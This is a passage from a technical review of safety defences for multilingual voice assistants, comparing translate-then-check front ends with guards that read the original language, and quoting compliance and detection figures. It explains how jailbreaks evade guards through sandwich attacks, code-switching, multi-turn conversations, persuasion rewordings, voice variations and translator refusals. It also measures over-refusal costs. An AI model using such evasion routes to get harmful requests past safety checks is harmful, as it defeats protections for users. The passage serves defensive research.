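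Papi and colleagues tested conversations in Mandarin mixed with English words. Whisper scored 69.7 when it translated the speech directly and 78.8 when it passed a transcript to Aya. The same change raised SeamlessM4T's score from 65.0 to 75.4. The speech-native Voxtral scored 79.1. A strong language model therefore seems to help with mixed speech, whether the system translates the audio directly or from a transcript, although both Mandarin and English have plenty of training data. In Yorùbá mixed with English, where recognisers get almost half the words wrong, the language model would have far fewer correct words to translate.

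The designer of a front end also has to choose how much speech to translate at once. Translating sentence by sentence is faster, because the system can start before the speaker finishes, but it removes context. For example, in the Swahili "Polisi wamemkamata tena. Anauza unga." (The police have arrested him again. He sells unga.), "unga" can mean flour or drugs. A model that receives only the second sentence will probably translate it as "He sells flour." If the model receives both sentences, the arrest is a good reason to translate "unga" as "drugs".

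Context matters even more when a speaker switches languages between sentences. If someone names a dangerous product in English and then asks in Swahili how to use it, a front end that translates only the Swahili could send the check a question about "it" without the English sentence needed to understand the request.

The effect of input length on translation quality depends on the system. When Papi and colleagues tested systems on whole English talks and on the same talks split into sentences, several cascades did as well or slightly better on the whole talks, but two speech-native models, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio, lost more than 90% of their score. A developer would need to test the chosen system on long recordings before relying on whole-utterance translation. Splitting the speech instead requires finding where sentences end, which is difficult when a transcript has no punctuation.

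### Why better translation can increase harmful answers

A better translation makes a request's intent clearer to the safety check, but also to the answering model if that model receives the English. This is consistent with the correlation Marx and Dunaiski found, in text, between translation quality and jailbreak success.

Suppose 100 people make harmful requests, and the answering model receives only the English. When the intent survives translation, the system gives harmful help 20% of the time and refuses the rest. This is close to the average English rate for the new Nigerian prompts in *TukaBench*. When the intent is lost, the reply is useless. Improving the translator would then have these effects:

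| Requests that keep their intent | Harmful answers | Refusals | Useless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 80 | 16 | 64 | 20 |

Refusals rise by 24, but harmful answers also rise from 10 to 16. To keep harmful answers at 10, the system would have to refuse 87.5% of the requests it understood instead of 80%. A developer who upgrades the translator therefore needs to test the safety check again, even if the check hasn't changed.

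The style of translation could matter too, because spelling out a harmful request would make it easier both to recognise and to follow. Gemini's translations were sometimes more than twice as long as the reference. Maltais and colleagues read the 50 longest outputs from the speech-native models and found that all were accurate paraphrases that spelled out what the speaker had expressed more briefly.

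This is not a reason to prefer bad translation, which fails harmless speakers just as often. Bad translation also protects nobody in gate placement, because the answering model receives the original speech. A better translation can only help the check there.

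## Step three: checking the English text, compared with checking the original language

A guard model can check the front end's English text for harm. A cascade also produces a transcript in the original language, which a guard that reads Hausa or Yorùbá could check instead, avoiding translation errors. Researchers have tested both approaches, but only on written text, so the results don't reflect the effect of speech recognition errors.

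### Toxic comments in 17 languages

The broadest comparison is *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by a team mainly at Meta. It uses ten public datasets of online comments in 17 languages, labelled by people as toxic or not. The team built 27 pipelines from five translation systems and nine classifiers. Some translated each comment into English before classifying it, and others classified the original.

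Most of the classifiers give a comment a score, and a developer chooses the threshold above which to block it. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also blocks more harmless ones. To compare pipelines without choosing a threshold, the team used the area under the curve, or AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(t)\; d\,\text{FPR}(t)$$

TPR is the share of toxic comments that score above the threshold *t*, and FPR is the share of harmless comments that do. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

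The team compared the best translating pipeline in each language with two kinds of classifier that read the original. Classifiers of the first kind had learned from different data, as when a classifier trained on French social media posts has to judge French video comments. Translating first beat these in 13 of 16 languages. Classifiers of the second kind had learned from the same kind of data as the test. Only seven languages had one, and translating first won in three of them. These are some of the AUC scores:

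| Language | Original text, different training data | Original text, matching training data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |

The 13 wins are weaker evidence for translating first than they seem. In Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, translating first won with a score below 0.5, so neither approach was usable. The comments in these four languages come from one collection, whose Hindi comments also gave scores below 0.5, so the data may be at fault. If the collection's labels were reversed, for example, the classifiers that read the original would have won in all four languages. If we exclude the six languages in which both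 approaches scored below 0.5, translating first won in nine of the remaining ten, but none of those ten is a low-resource language.

The comparison also favoured translation, because the team reported the best of many combinations of translator and classifier. When they used the same multilingual classifier on the English translation and the original text, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

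The Amharic result is the most encouraging for a front end. Amharic had the least web text of the 17 languages, yet its comments, translated by the fairly small Llama 3.1 8B, got the highest score. However, this result comes from only one collection of comments, and a near-perfect score in a language with so little web text needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### What translation has to beat

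Amharic was also an exception to the general trend. The team used the same two classifiers throughout, an English one for translations and one that covers 102 languages for originals. The advantage of translating first grew with the amount of web text in the language and the quality of the translation. Translating first therefore helped least in the languages with the least data, and the team warns that it could widen the gap between languages.

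Another experiment seems to contradict this. The team used Llama 3.1 8B to detect toxic comments, both in the original language and in English translation. It was more accurate on the translations for six of the seven low-resource languages.

The two results are consistent because they compare translation with different alternatives. The first alternative was a classifier that had learned to detect toxicity and could process the original language to some extent. The second was a general language model that handles low-resource languages badly, and even a rough translation can help such a model. The case for translating is therefore strong if a developer's only alternative is an English-centred guard, and weaker if a guard trained for the language exists.

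Translation helped, and so did using a specialised classifier. After translation, a small English toxicity classifier beat the Llama judge in six of the seven low-resource languages, so a specialised check may do better than a general model even on English text.

All of this concerns toxic comments, not requests for harmful help. A clumsy translation may preserve an insult but obscure the purpose of a request.

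### Translators that refuse

A language model with safety training may refuse to translate harmful text. If the front end treats the refusal as the translation, the guard receives a harmless English sentence such as "I can't help with that" and approves it. This does little damage in replacement placement, because the answering model receives the same sentence, but in gate placement the answering model would receive the original harmful speech.

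Fine-tuning can remove these refusals. *Translate, then Detect* trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary translation examples, which lowered its refusal rate in every language. Annotators checked a sample of comments that a refusal detector had flagged and found that the fine-tuned model had translated all of them. Fine-tuning also raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages. Most of these were well-resourced, and detection sometimes got worse in low-resource languages, so a developer would have to weigh fewer refusals against the risk of poorer detection.

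Another option is to detect refusals and act on them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model from Astroware AI, describes how a translator refused in Swahili while the developers were preparing training data. Their filter looked for English refusal phrases and missed it, so the refusal entered the data labelled as a harmless prompt. They replaced the filter with a model that turns each output into a numerical representation and compares it with 16 standard refusals. Refusals in various languages scored 0.85 to 0.95 for similarity and translations scored 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated them well.

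A front end could use the same method and send a refused request to a second translator. Blocking the request outright would be riskier, because annotators in *Translate, then Detect* found that only 40% of the Levantine Arabic outputs flagged as refusals really were refusals.

Models built only for translation are less likely to refuse, but they may translate harmful text badly if their training data contained little of it. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) suspected that their initial translation model had this problem, and they trained it further on harmful text.

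### A guard with its own translator

X-Guard is the closest published system to the checking stage of the defence, although its input is typed. The prompt in *SpeechJBB* asked one model to translate a request silently and judge it, whereas X-Guard gives these jobs to separate components:

1. A detector identifies the language and sends English text straight to the safety model.
2. A translation model turns other text into English. If the detector finds several languages arranged in the style of a known attack, the system translates the parts one at a time.
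3. A safety model with 3 billion parameters writes a short assessment of the English, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the type of harm.

Upadhayay and Behzadan built the translator from mBART-50, which supports about 50 languages. They used Google's translation service to translate about 39,000 model replies from English into 132 languages, then trained mBART to translate them back. Its BLEU score rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages it already supported, and from 3.62 to 19.07 in the new ones, which is a large improvement but still a low score.

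They tested the whole system on 500 replies from a model that would answer harmful requests. The results were much worse outside English:

| Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Unsafe texts missed | 4% | 35% |
| Safe texts flagged | 1% | 23% |

The safety model always reads English, so the drop must come from earlier stages, mainly translation. A guard that flagged nearly a quarter of harmless texts would be hard to use in a public service, even if it caught all the harmful ones.

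Accuracy also varied widely among African languages:

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Xhosa | 72.6% |
| Swahili | 72.4% |
| Zulu | 70.2% |
| Amharic | 65.7% |
| Igbo | 60.3% |
| Yorùbá | 59.2% |
| Hausa | 57.9% |
| Chichewa | 56.0% |
| Bambara | 54.4% |

About 55% of the test texts were unsafe, so a guard that labelled everything unsafe would have done about as well as X-Guard did in Bambara. The two highest-scoring languages, Xhosa and Swahili, are the only ones in the table that mBART-50 supported from the start.

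Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, but don't name the languages. Two likely cases are Bambara, where training improved the BLEU score by only 2.5 points, and Manipuri, spoken in north-east India, where BLEU rose by 1.5 points and accuracy was 53.8%. Yorùbá is harder to explain, because its BLEU score rose by 40 points, yet the guard still misjudged about two texts in five. The translations may have matched most of the reference wording but lost the words that mattered for safety, which would barely lower the BLEU score.

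Adding so many languages also seems to have made translation worse for some of the earlier ones. In Spanish, BLEU fell by 3.2 points, and X-Guard's accuracy was 70.8%. Llama Guard 3 8B, which classifies Spanish text directly, scored 80.6% on the same texts. Llama Guard was also more accurate in French and Italian, while X-Guard was more accurate in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai. X-Guard's largest lead was in Hindi, at 85.0% to 72.8%.

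A rough translation can still be good enough for a safety check. In a Maithili example, the writer says that villagers plan to burn down a government office and asks how to do it. The translation was inaccurate but kept the intention to damage a building, and the safety model labelled it unsafe.

The test probably makes translation look easier than it would be for a voice assistant. Machine translation produced both the non-English test texts and the translator's training data, so the translator was tested on the kind of language it was trained on. The texts were also model replies rather than users' requests, and a reply usually contains more clues to harm than a short spoken question.

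### Questions hidden between other questions

X-Guard did better on the multilingual attack that its detector is designed to detect. Upadhayay and Behzadan call this a sandwich attack because it places a harmful question between two harmless ones in other languages. They built 100 prompts in this style from Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, with a harmful question in half of them. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

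Splitting the prompt into separate questions may have helped as much as translating it. The result also can't be applied directly to code-switching within a sentence, because the system has no clear point at which to split the prompt.

The sandwich attack defeats some guards that read the original language, but not all of them. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained a guard that reads the original and tested it on sandwich prompts made from MultiJail. Its F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, fell from 96.5% on plain prompts to 92.4% on sandwiched ones. The F1 of Llama Guard 3, which also reads the original, fell from 77.1% to 8.7%.

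### How a guard can learn a language without safety data

A guard for the original language seems to need labelled safety examples in that language, which hardly exist for most low-resource languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages with examples in only 13. They took XLM-R, an encoder already trained on text in all 100, and first worked out which languages it represents similarly.

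They translated the MultiJail prompts into every language and ran them through XLM-R, which produces a list of numbers (a vector) for each piece of a word. They averaged these to get one vector per sentence, then averaged the sentences to get one vector per language:

$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\ell,i}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_{\ell,i}} h_{\ell,i,t}\right)$$

Here *h* is the vector for piece *t* of sentence *i* in language *ℓ*, *T* is the number of pieces in the sentence, and *N* is the number of sentences. The k-means method then sorted the 100 language vectors into eight clusters, placing each language in the cluster with the nearest average.

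Bansal and Mishra chose one or two languages they considered high-resource from each cluster. The 13 they chose included Swahili, which Deng and colleagues class as low-resource. They machine-translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe. They hoped that what it learned in Hindi, for instance, would carry over to the languages that XLM-R represents similarly.

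This worked well within the Indian cluster. A guard trained only on Hindi had an average F1 of 85.6% across 15 languages, compared with 78.0% for one trained only on Sindhi, which has far less data. The Hindi guard scored slightly higher in Sindhi (86.1%) than a guard trained on Sindhi (85.6%).

The clusters may matter less than the encoder, though. On a group of East and South-East Asian languages, a guard trained on Chinese, which is in the same cluster, scored 85.8%, and one trained on Hindi, which is not, scored 85.1%. Most of the ability seems to have carried over whichever language the guard was trained on.

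### Comparing the two kinds of guard

Bansal and Mishra tested the full guard on translations of six English benchmarks into 11 languages that were not among the 13, all of which they class as low-resource. X-Guard's results cover the same languages. The tests differ, and so do the details of how the two papers calculate F1, so the useful comparison is between each guard's score in a language and its own score in English:

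| Language | X-Guard (translates first) | CREST-Large (reads the original) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 86.3% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 84.7% |
| Sinhala | 78.1% | 84.1% |
| Pashto | 75.8% | 83.7% |
| Afrikaans | 74.6% | 84.0% |
| Javanese | 72.8% | 86.3% |
| Hausa | 57.5% | 83.9% |

X-Guard's score drops by almost 40 points from English to Hausa, while CREST-Large's drops by fewer than three. On these figures, a small guard that reads the original language would be a far better choice for Hausa than translating first. It would also be quicker, because it wouldn't have to wait for a translation.

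Part of CREST's stability comes from the choice of benchmarks. Three of the six, HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score an F1 of 100% on them. JailbreakBench is more informative because it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and flagging everything would score 66.7%. Bansal and Mishra report an F1 on JailbreakBench of 78.1% in English, 71.5% in Hausa and 68.6% in Thai. At scores this close to 66.7%, F1 alone can't distinguish a guard with evenly balanced errors from one that flags far too many harmless requests.

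Other guards that read the original language also have small reported losses outside English. MrGuard's developers trained it on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, its F1 was 91.0% in the five languages used in its training and 86.9% in three others, including Swahili. On MultiJail prompts that mix languages, its F1 was 96.7%, 1.5 points below its English score. This MultiJail test also has no harmless prompts.

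In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) turned a language model built for South-East Asia into a guard by training a small set of added weights. Its F1 on prompts in English and nine regional languages rose from 26% to 98%. The original model could process these languages but could not reliably detect unsafe prompts. Llama Guard caught 59% of harmful prompts in English, 50% across the ten languages, and 41% when the multilingual prompts were jailbreaks. Shan and Yang built the benchmark themselves, so SEALGuard may do worse on prompts from other sources.

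Few of these guards support Yorùbá or Zulu, but HaloGuard's training data cover both, along with Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Somali and Swahili. Its main published result, an average F1 of 90.9% for the smaller of its two models, comes from seven benchmarks that are essentially in English, so it is weak evidence of how well HaloGuard performs in African languages.

Translating first avoids a risk that emerged during the development of HaloGuard. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The guard learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as probably harmful, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers fixed this by translating a matching harmless example for every harmful one. A guard that receives only English can't learn to treat a script as a sign of harm, although it might learn to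 treat the odd phrasing of a machine translation as one.

Training a guard on the original language still requires good translation. Most of the non-English training examples for CREST, MrGuard and HaloGuard came from translation systems. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that repeated words affected more than 27% of one system's Yorùbá output. But developers can filter out such errors before training, whereas a front end has to translate each request correctly while the caller waits.

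### The same guard in two languages

Different guards and tests make it hard to isolate the effect of translation. Bansal and Mishra come closest to isolating it with IndicSafe, a set of prompts about harms specific to India. They ran both sizes of CREST on the prompts in Indian languages and again on English translations. They also ran several other guards on the English version:

| Guard | Original languages | English translation |
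|---|---|---|
| CREST-Base | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| CREST-Large | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| WalledGuard-C (English only) | – | 88.1% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (17 languages) | – | 91.4% |

Translation raised the F1 of both CREST models by about three points. More importantly, WalledGuard-C, which is about the same size as CREST-Large, scored six points higher on the English translations than CREST-Large did on the originals. This favours the front end, because English guards are strong enough to more than make up for what a good translation loses.

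The advantage of checking the English text depends heavily on the quality of the translation. The prompts were typed, so the translator did not have to work from a transcript with a quarter of its words wrong, as it would in a front end for spoken Yorùbá. Indian languages such as Hindi also have better translation systems than most African languages. X-Guard's results in Hausa show that the advantage of English disappears quickly when the translation is poor.

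### Harms that an English policy leaves out

The check can also fail on a perfect translation if the guard's safety policy doesn't cover the harm. Suppose someone says in Swahili, "Andika tangazo kwamba jirani yangu ni mchawi" (Write a notice that my neighbour is a witch). In parts of East Africa, such an accusation can get a person killed. A guard whose policy covers threats, slurs and weapons might treat the English sentence as a joke or the start of a story.

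Results on Cultural Kaleidoscope, another benchmark that Bansal and Mishra used to test for harms that depend on local norms, suggest that this is a real weakness. Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2% on the English version of IndicSafe but only 26.9% on Cultural Kaleidoscope. The larger CREST model fell from 84.9% to 56.8%. WalledGuard-C, which supports only English, scored 67.4% on Cultural Kaleidoscope, so covering more languages did not guarantee better results on cultural harms.

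Training on local examples may help more. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful and harmless prompts with slang and references to local places, institutions and food. They translated each version back into English and measured how similar it was to the original prompt. Training ran in rounds, starting with the prompts that had changed least and ending with those that had changed most. Leaving out this ordering lowered F1 by 0.98 to 2.25 points on three benchmarks.

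A translating front end would be most likely to distort the prompts that changed the most. If a guard can learn to handle them in the original language, it could catch requests that an English check would miss. But the evidence for this is indirect, because a language model invented the local details. Prompts from people who live in the region, like those that Nigerian writers contributed to *TukaBench*, would make a better test.

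### Checking both texts

A developer who uses a cascade can check both texts, with one guard for the transcript and another for the English translation. Blocking a request if either guard flags it would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones.

Suppose each guard misses 35% of harmful requests and flags 23% of harmless ones, as X-Guard did outside English, and their errors are independent. If the system blocked every request that either guard flagged, it would miss only 12% of harmful requests (0.35 × 0.35) but block 41% of harmless ones (1 − 0.77 × 0.77). The system could instead ask the speaker to rephrase when only one guard flags the request, which would block fewer people but cause more interruptions.

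The real gain would be smaller because the two guards' errors would not be independent. If the recogniser drops the harmful word, the word is missing from both the transcript and the English translation, so both guards will pass the request.

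## Where the English text goes, and what the whole chain gains

A guard's effect depends partly on whether the answering model receives the English text, as in replacement placement, or the original speech, as in gate placement. A short formula can estimate the harmful compliance rate for each placement. Most of the figures available for these formulas come from typed prompts, so the results illustrate how the defence would behave but don't measure it on speech.

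### Replacing the speech with English

In replacement placement, the English text either keeps the intent of a harmful request or garbles it. Let *s* be the meaning survival rate, *a*<sub>E</sub> the model's harmful compliance rate in English, and *g* the rate at which it still gives the harmful help when the text is garbled. The rate for the whole system is then:

$$H_{\text{replacement}} = s\,a_E + (1-s)\,g$$

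The front end reduces harm if this is lower than *a*<sub>L</sub>, the model's harmful compliance rate in the original language.

*TukaBench* provides both *a*<sub>E</sub> and *a*<sub>L</sub> for typed prompts. The table below uses three values of *s*, on the assumption that garbled requests never get harmful help (*g* = 0). By the earlier rule of thumb that intent depends on three words, *s* = 0.8 corresponds to the best recogniser on spontaneous Swahili and *s* = 0.6 to the best on read Zulu, not counting translation errors.

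| Model and prompts | Original language | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct translations into Yorùbá | 58% | 2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Average of 16 models, all prompts, six languages | 17.2% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| Grok-4, all prompts, six languages | 9.0% | 23.1% | 18.5% | 13.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gains a lot because it refuses much better in English. Even if it complied with every garbled request, its rate at *s* = 0.6 would be 41.2%, well below 58%.

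With the front end, Grok-4 would comply with more harmful requests, and its rate would fall back to 9.0% only if the front end lost the intent of about 61% of requests. Across all the prompts, six of the 16 models complied more often in English than in the African languages, including Claude Opus 4.8 (10.9% against 7.5%). A perfect front end would raise harmful compliance in all six.

The average row shows that a low *s* can reduce harmful compliance without making the models refuse more often. The models refused 78.1% of harmful requests in English, so at *s* = 0.8 they would refuse about 62.5% of all harmful requests, almost the same as the 62.7% they already refused in the African languages. Harmful compliance would fall from 17.2% to 12.6% only because more people would get useless replies. If the front end garbles harmless requests just as often, one in five ordinary callers would get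 a useless reply too.

The assumption that *g* is zero is also generous. A translation could lose the word that would trigger a refusal but keep enough detail for a useful answer. For the average model at *s* = 0.6, the gain disappears once *g* reaches 19.3%. If *g* is higher than *a*<sub>E</sub>, worse translation makes the system more harmful. To measure *g*, researchers would need harmful recordings, faulty translations of them, and judges who know what each speaker asked for.

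Typed prompts may also give the wrong baseline, because a speech-native model's compliance rate can differ between speech and text. In *JALMBench*, 12 models complied with 21.5% of harmful requests in spoken English and 17.0% of the same requests in writing. LLaMA-Omni accounts for much of the gap, at 58.9% for speech and 9.6% for text, while Qwen2-Audio was almost equal at 7.3% and 6.9%. Replacing speech with text could therefore make LLaMA-Omni much safer even for English speakers. But harmful compliance tended to be lower when the spoken requests were translated into other languages, perhaps because the models had seen little training data in them. A front end that turns those requests back into English could remove some of this accidental protection.

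### Checking the English and answering the speech

For gate placement, let *t* be the share of harmful requests that the gate blocks when the English is intact, and *t*<sub>0</sub> the share it blocks when the English is garbled. The harmful compliance rate is then:

$$H_{\text{gate}} = a_L\left(1 - s\,t - (1-s)\,t_0\right)$$

The part in brackets is the share of harmful requests that pass the gate. Suppose *s* is 0.6 and the gate blocks 90% of intact requests and 10% of garbled ones. It then lets through 42% of harmful requests (1 − 0.54 − 0.04).

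A developer can also put the same guard in front of a model that receives only the English. With these assumed values, and *g* still at zero, the three designs compare as follows:

| Model | No front end | Replacement | Gate | Replacement with the same guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Yorùbá | 58% | 1.2% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| Average of 16 models | 17.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Grok-4 | 9.0% | 13.9% | 3.8% | 1.4% |

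A gate can only remove answers the model would otherwise have given, so it can't raise harmful compliance on a given set of requests. That makes it the safer choice for Grok-4. It helps Claude Haiku 4.5 much less, because that model still answers in the language where its refusals are weak.

Replacement with a guard has the lowest rates, but it still gives a useless reply whenever it loses the speaker's meaning. It also needs a reasonably good guard. With perfect translation, the guard would have to block at least 61% of harmful requests to bring Grok-4 back down to its original rate of 9.0%.

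Of every 100 harmful requests in this example, 36 pass the gate because the English text lost their intent, and six pass because the guard misjudged an intact text. As with "Heat down" and "Feet down", the answering model may still understand the requests whose English was garbled, because it hears the audio. A perfect guard would lower the share that passes only from 42% to 36%, whereas raising *s* to 0.8 would lower it to 26%.

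The gate formula assumes that requests which pass the gate are as likely as others to get a harmful answer. But a cleverly disguised request may get past both the guard and the model, which would make the gate less useful than the formula suggests. A mumbled request may be unintelligible to both the recogniser and the model, which would make the remaining harm lower. For the average model, the rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from zero, if the gate blocks every request that would get harmful help, to the original 17.2%, if all of those requests are among the 42% that pass.

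Attackers will look for requests that get past both. Feng and colleagues found that VoiceShield cut the success rate of openly spoken jailbreak instructions from 17.6% to 0.4%. But when an attacker could try 20 versions of a request, varying the language, accent, emotion and speaking rate, VoiceShield only reduced the success rate from 45.8% to 44.1%. VoiceShield classifies the audio directly, not a translation of it, so a translating gate would have different weaknesses, but it would still face attackers who keep trying until a request gets through.

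### Conversations that already work in English

The case for translation is weakest when an attack already succeeds in English, as the long typed conversations did in Marx and Dunaiski's tests. Replacing the Zulu text with a perfect English translation would have raised the average success rate of the automated Zulu conversations from 49.1% to 72.7%.

Among the native speakers who carried on the conversations themselves, the three Zulu speakers succeeded in 29.2% to 78.8% of their attempts, and the three English speakers in 79.5% to 93.8%. Even the most successful Zulu speaker did slightly worse than the least successful English speaker. With so few people, this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that English would have protected the models.

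A gate will block few of these attacks if its guard reads one message at a time, because each message in such a conversation can look harmless. The guard would have to read the whole conversation, and the translation would have to preserve enough of it. If each of five messages has an independent 80% chance of keeping its meaning, all five keep it in only 33% of conversations (0.8⁵). The guard may not need all five, but the translation could lose the meaning of an early message that the later ones depend on. To cut a success rate of 72.7% to 10%, the gate would have to block about 86% of these conversations.

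It is unclear whether speech makes attacks over several turns easier. *JALMBench* did not test them, but it reports that Gemini 2.0 and SALMoNN often replied to a harmful request with something like "Sure" and then stopped. A second spoken message might get the rest of the answer.

### Checking the reply

A guard can also check the model's reply. This can catch some attacks that the gate misses, because a harmful reply is evidence of how the model interpreted the request, even if the transcript looked innocent.

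*JALMBench* tested this on its 12 speech models by having Llama Guard 3 check their answers. Harmful compliance with plain spoken requests fell from 21.5% to 0.4%. The average over plain requests and eight kinds of attack fell by only about a third, from 53.7% to 35.7%. Attacks that used persuasion still succeeded 82.1% of the time, down from 90.4%.

The persuasion figure looks worse than it would for a single request, because the team counted an attack as successful if any of 40 rewordings worked. If all 40 drew harmful replies and a filter independently caught each one with 90% probability, the chance that at least one got through would be 98.5% (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). Llama Guard still slowed three attacks that rely on repeated attempts, including the persuasion attack, by more than doubling the average number of tries needed to succeed.

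Checking replies had little effect on how well the models answered 455 harmless spoken quiz questions. The most effective of three safety prompts lowered average harmful compliance slightly further, to 34.1%, but reduced quiz accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points.

In replacement placement, the model replies in English, so an English guard can check the reply before the system translates it back. In gate placement, the model may answer in Yorùbá, so the developer needs either a guard that works in Yorùbá or another translation. That translation would at least start from text without recognition errors, because the model wrote it.

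### Combining two checks

Most callers are harmless, so a service that checks both the transcript and the English translation will wrongly block many of them if it blocks a request whenever either guard flags it.

Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Each guard catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

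| Rule | Harmful requests blocked (of 10) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Use one guard | 8.0 | 500 |
| Block if either guard objects | 9.6 | 974 |
| Block only if both guards object | 6.4 | 25 |

Moving from one guard to the either-guard rule blocks 1.6 more harmful requests a day and 474 more harmless ones, or about 300 harmless requests for each harmful one. Both increases would be smaller if the two guards made some of the same errors. Searches up to October 2026 found no measurements of the either-guard rule on speech, so a developer would have to measure how often the guards' errors overlap on real calls.

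Choosing one guard per language may be better. A service could send Hausa transcripts to a guard like CREST, which performed far better in that language than X-Guard, and translate Hindi transcripts for an English guard. The service would need to identify the language correctly, but it wouldn't need to run a second guard on every call.

### Sending doubtful requests elsewhere

A system can grade requests by risk instead of simply labelling them safe or unsafe. In AudioGuard, Kang and colleagues give each kind of risk its own score and threshold. An ordered list of rules then determines whether to allow the audio, block it or send it for review. A rule applies when every score it lists is above that score's threshold. A front end could use the recogniser's confidence alongside these scores. It might block a request that looks harmful if confidence in the transcript is high, but send the same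 English text for review if confidence is low.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also proposes human review for audio that its model is unsure about, which it defines as a score between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from safe to malicious. But the paper's results suggest that review would catch few of the misses. With the threshold for flagging a clip at 0.5, the model missed seven of 300 malicious clips. Six of those scored below 0.2, too low to reach a reviewer.

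Training a guard on bad transcripts could reduce the number of doubtful cases. Kang and colleagues had a synthetic voice read their training texts and a recogniser transcribe them, so the guard learned from text with realistic mistakes. They report that this made it more reliable on transcripts. For a front end, developers could translate the texts into Yorùbá, have a synthetic voice read them, and turn the speech back into English, although the results would lack many of the errors that real callers cause.

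### Asking the speaker

The system could instead read its version of the question back to the speaker and ask whether it is right. The Hindi-speaking farmer who asked about mushrooms would hear a question about mosquitoes and could correct it. But reading back the transcript tests only the speech recognition. To test the translation as well, the system would have to translate the English back into Hindi, which can introduce new errors.

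Confirmation could help a lot. If *s* is 0.8, speakers notice three-quarters of the errors, and 80% of second attempts succeed, the survival rate would rise to 0.92 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8). The gain could be smaller in practice, because a recogniser that handles someone's accent poorly may fail on the same word twice.

If the system mistakenly turns a harmful request into a harmless sentence and reads it back, the speaker has no reason to correct it. In gate placement, the model would then receive the original speech and might answer the harmful request. A developer can prevent this by sending the model only the text that the speaker confirmed. Doubtful requests would then go through replacement placement, while clear ones could still go to the model as speech. People whose speech the system handles badly would need an extra exchange.

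### Wrong refusals in tests of audio defences

Audio defences can cause many wrong refusals even without a translation step, as VoiceShield did in the tests by Feng and colleagues. A written instruction telling the models to be careful caused even more:

| Defence | Plain harmful requests | Harmful requests told as stories | Best of 20 voice variations | Benign refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
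| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 16.2% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive instruction | 0.3% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The first three columns of figures are harmful compliance rates. The instruction protected the models far better than VoiceShield did, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests.

VoiceShield's developers, Ranjan and colleagues, report a much lower false-alarm rate of 0.15%, or one of 647 harmless clips. The wrongly flagged clip had a non-native accent and two people talking at once. The harmless clips, recorded by voice actors in a studio, include requests such as setting a timer or asking about the weather. Feng and colleagues used the much harder harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. Everyday callers' requests are probably somewhere in between, and a false-alarm rate means little without knowing which harmless requests were tested.

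Text guards can also have low false-alarm rates, at least on familiar material. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a guard designed to meet limits on both delay and false alarms. It wrongly flagged one of 238 harmless prompts, while a general model used without special training flagged 85. With one error in 238, the guard's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and the prompts did not come from a speech recogniser or a translator.

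### How much delay the checks add

The guard is usually quick. COGNIT-Guard averaged about 22 milliseconds per prompt. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that a small Whisper model needs 180 to 220 milliseconds to transcribe a clip and that a text moderator adds 50 to 100. Their own guard skips the transcript and takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card.

Larger systems are slower. Kang and colleagues measured 1.42 seconds per sample for AudioGuard, compared with 2.54 for GPT-Audio and 3.25 for Gemini 3 when those models judged the audio. They ran AudioGuard on their own hardware and called the other two over the internet, so network delay may account for part of the difference. None of these times includes translation into English.

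A guard can also save time by blocking requests before they reach the answering model. In Feng and colleagues' tests, VoiceShield added 0.136 seconds to each request. The average time still fell from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds for requests that all ten models refused, but rose from 6.35 to 6.57 seconds for requests that they all answered.

In gate placement, the front end can run while the model prepares its answer, as long as the system holds the answer until the check finishes. The models in that test took over five seconds to write their answers, so a two-second gate would have added no delay. In replacement placement, the model can't start until it has the English text, so the caller waits for every step.

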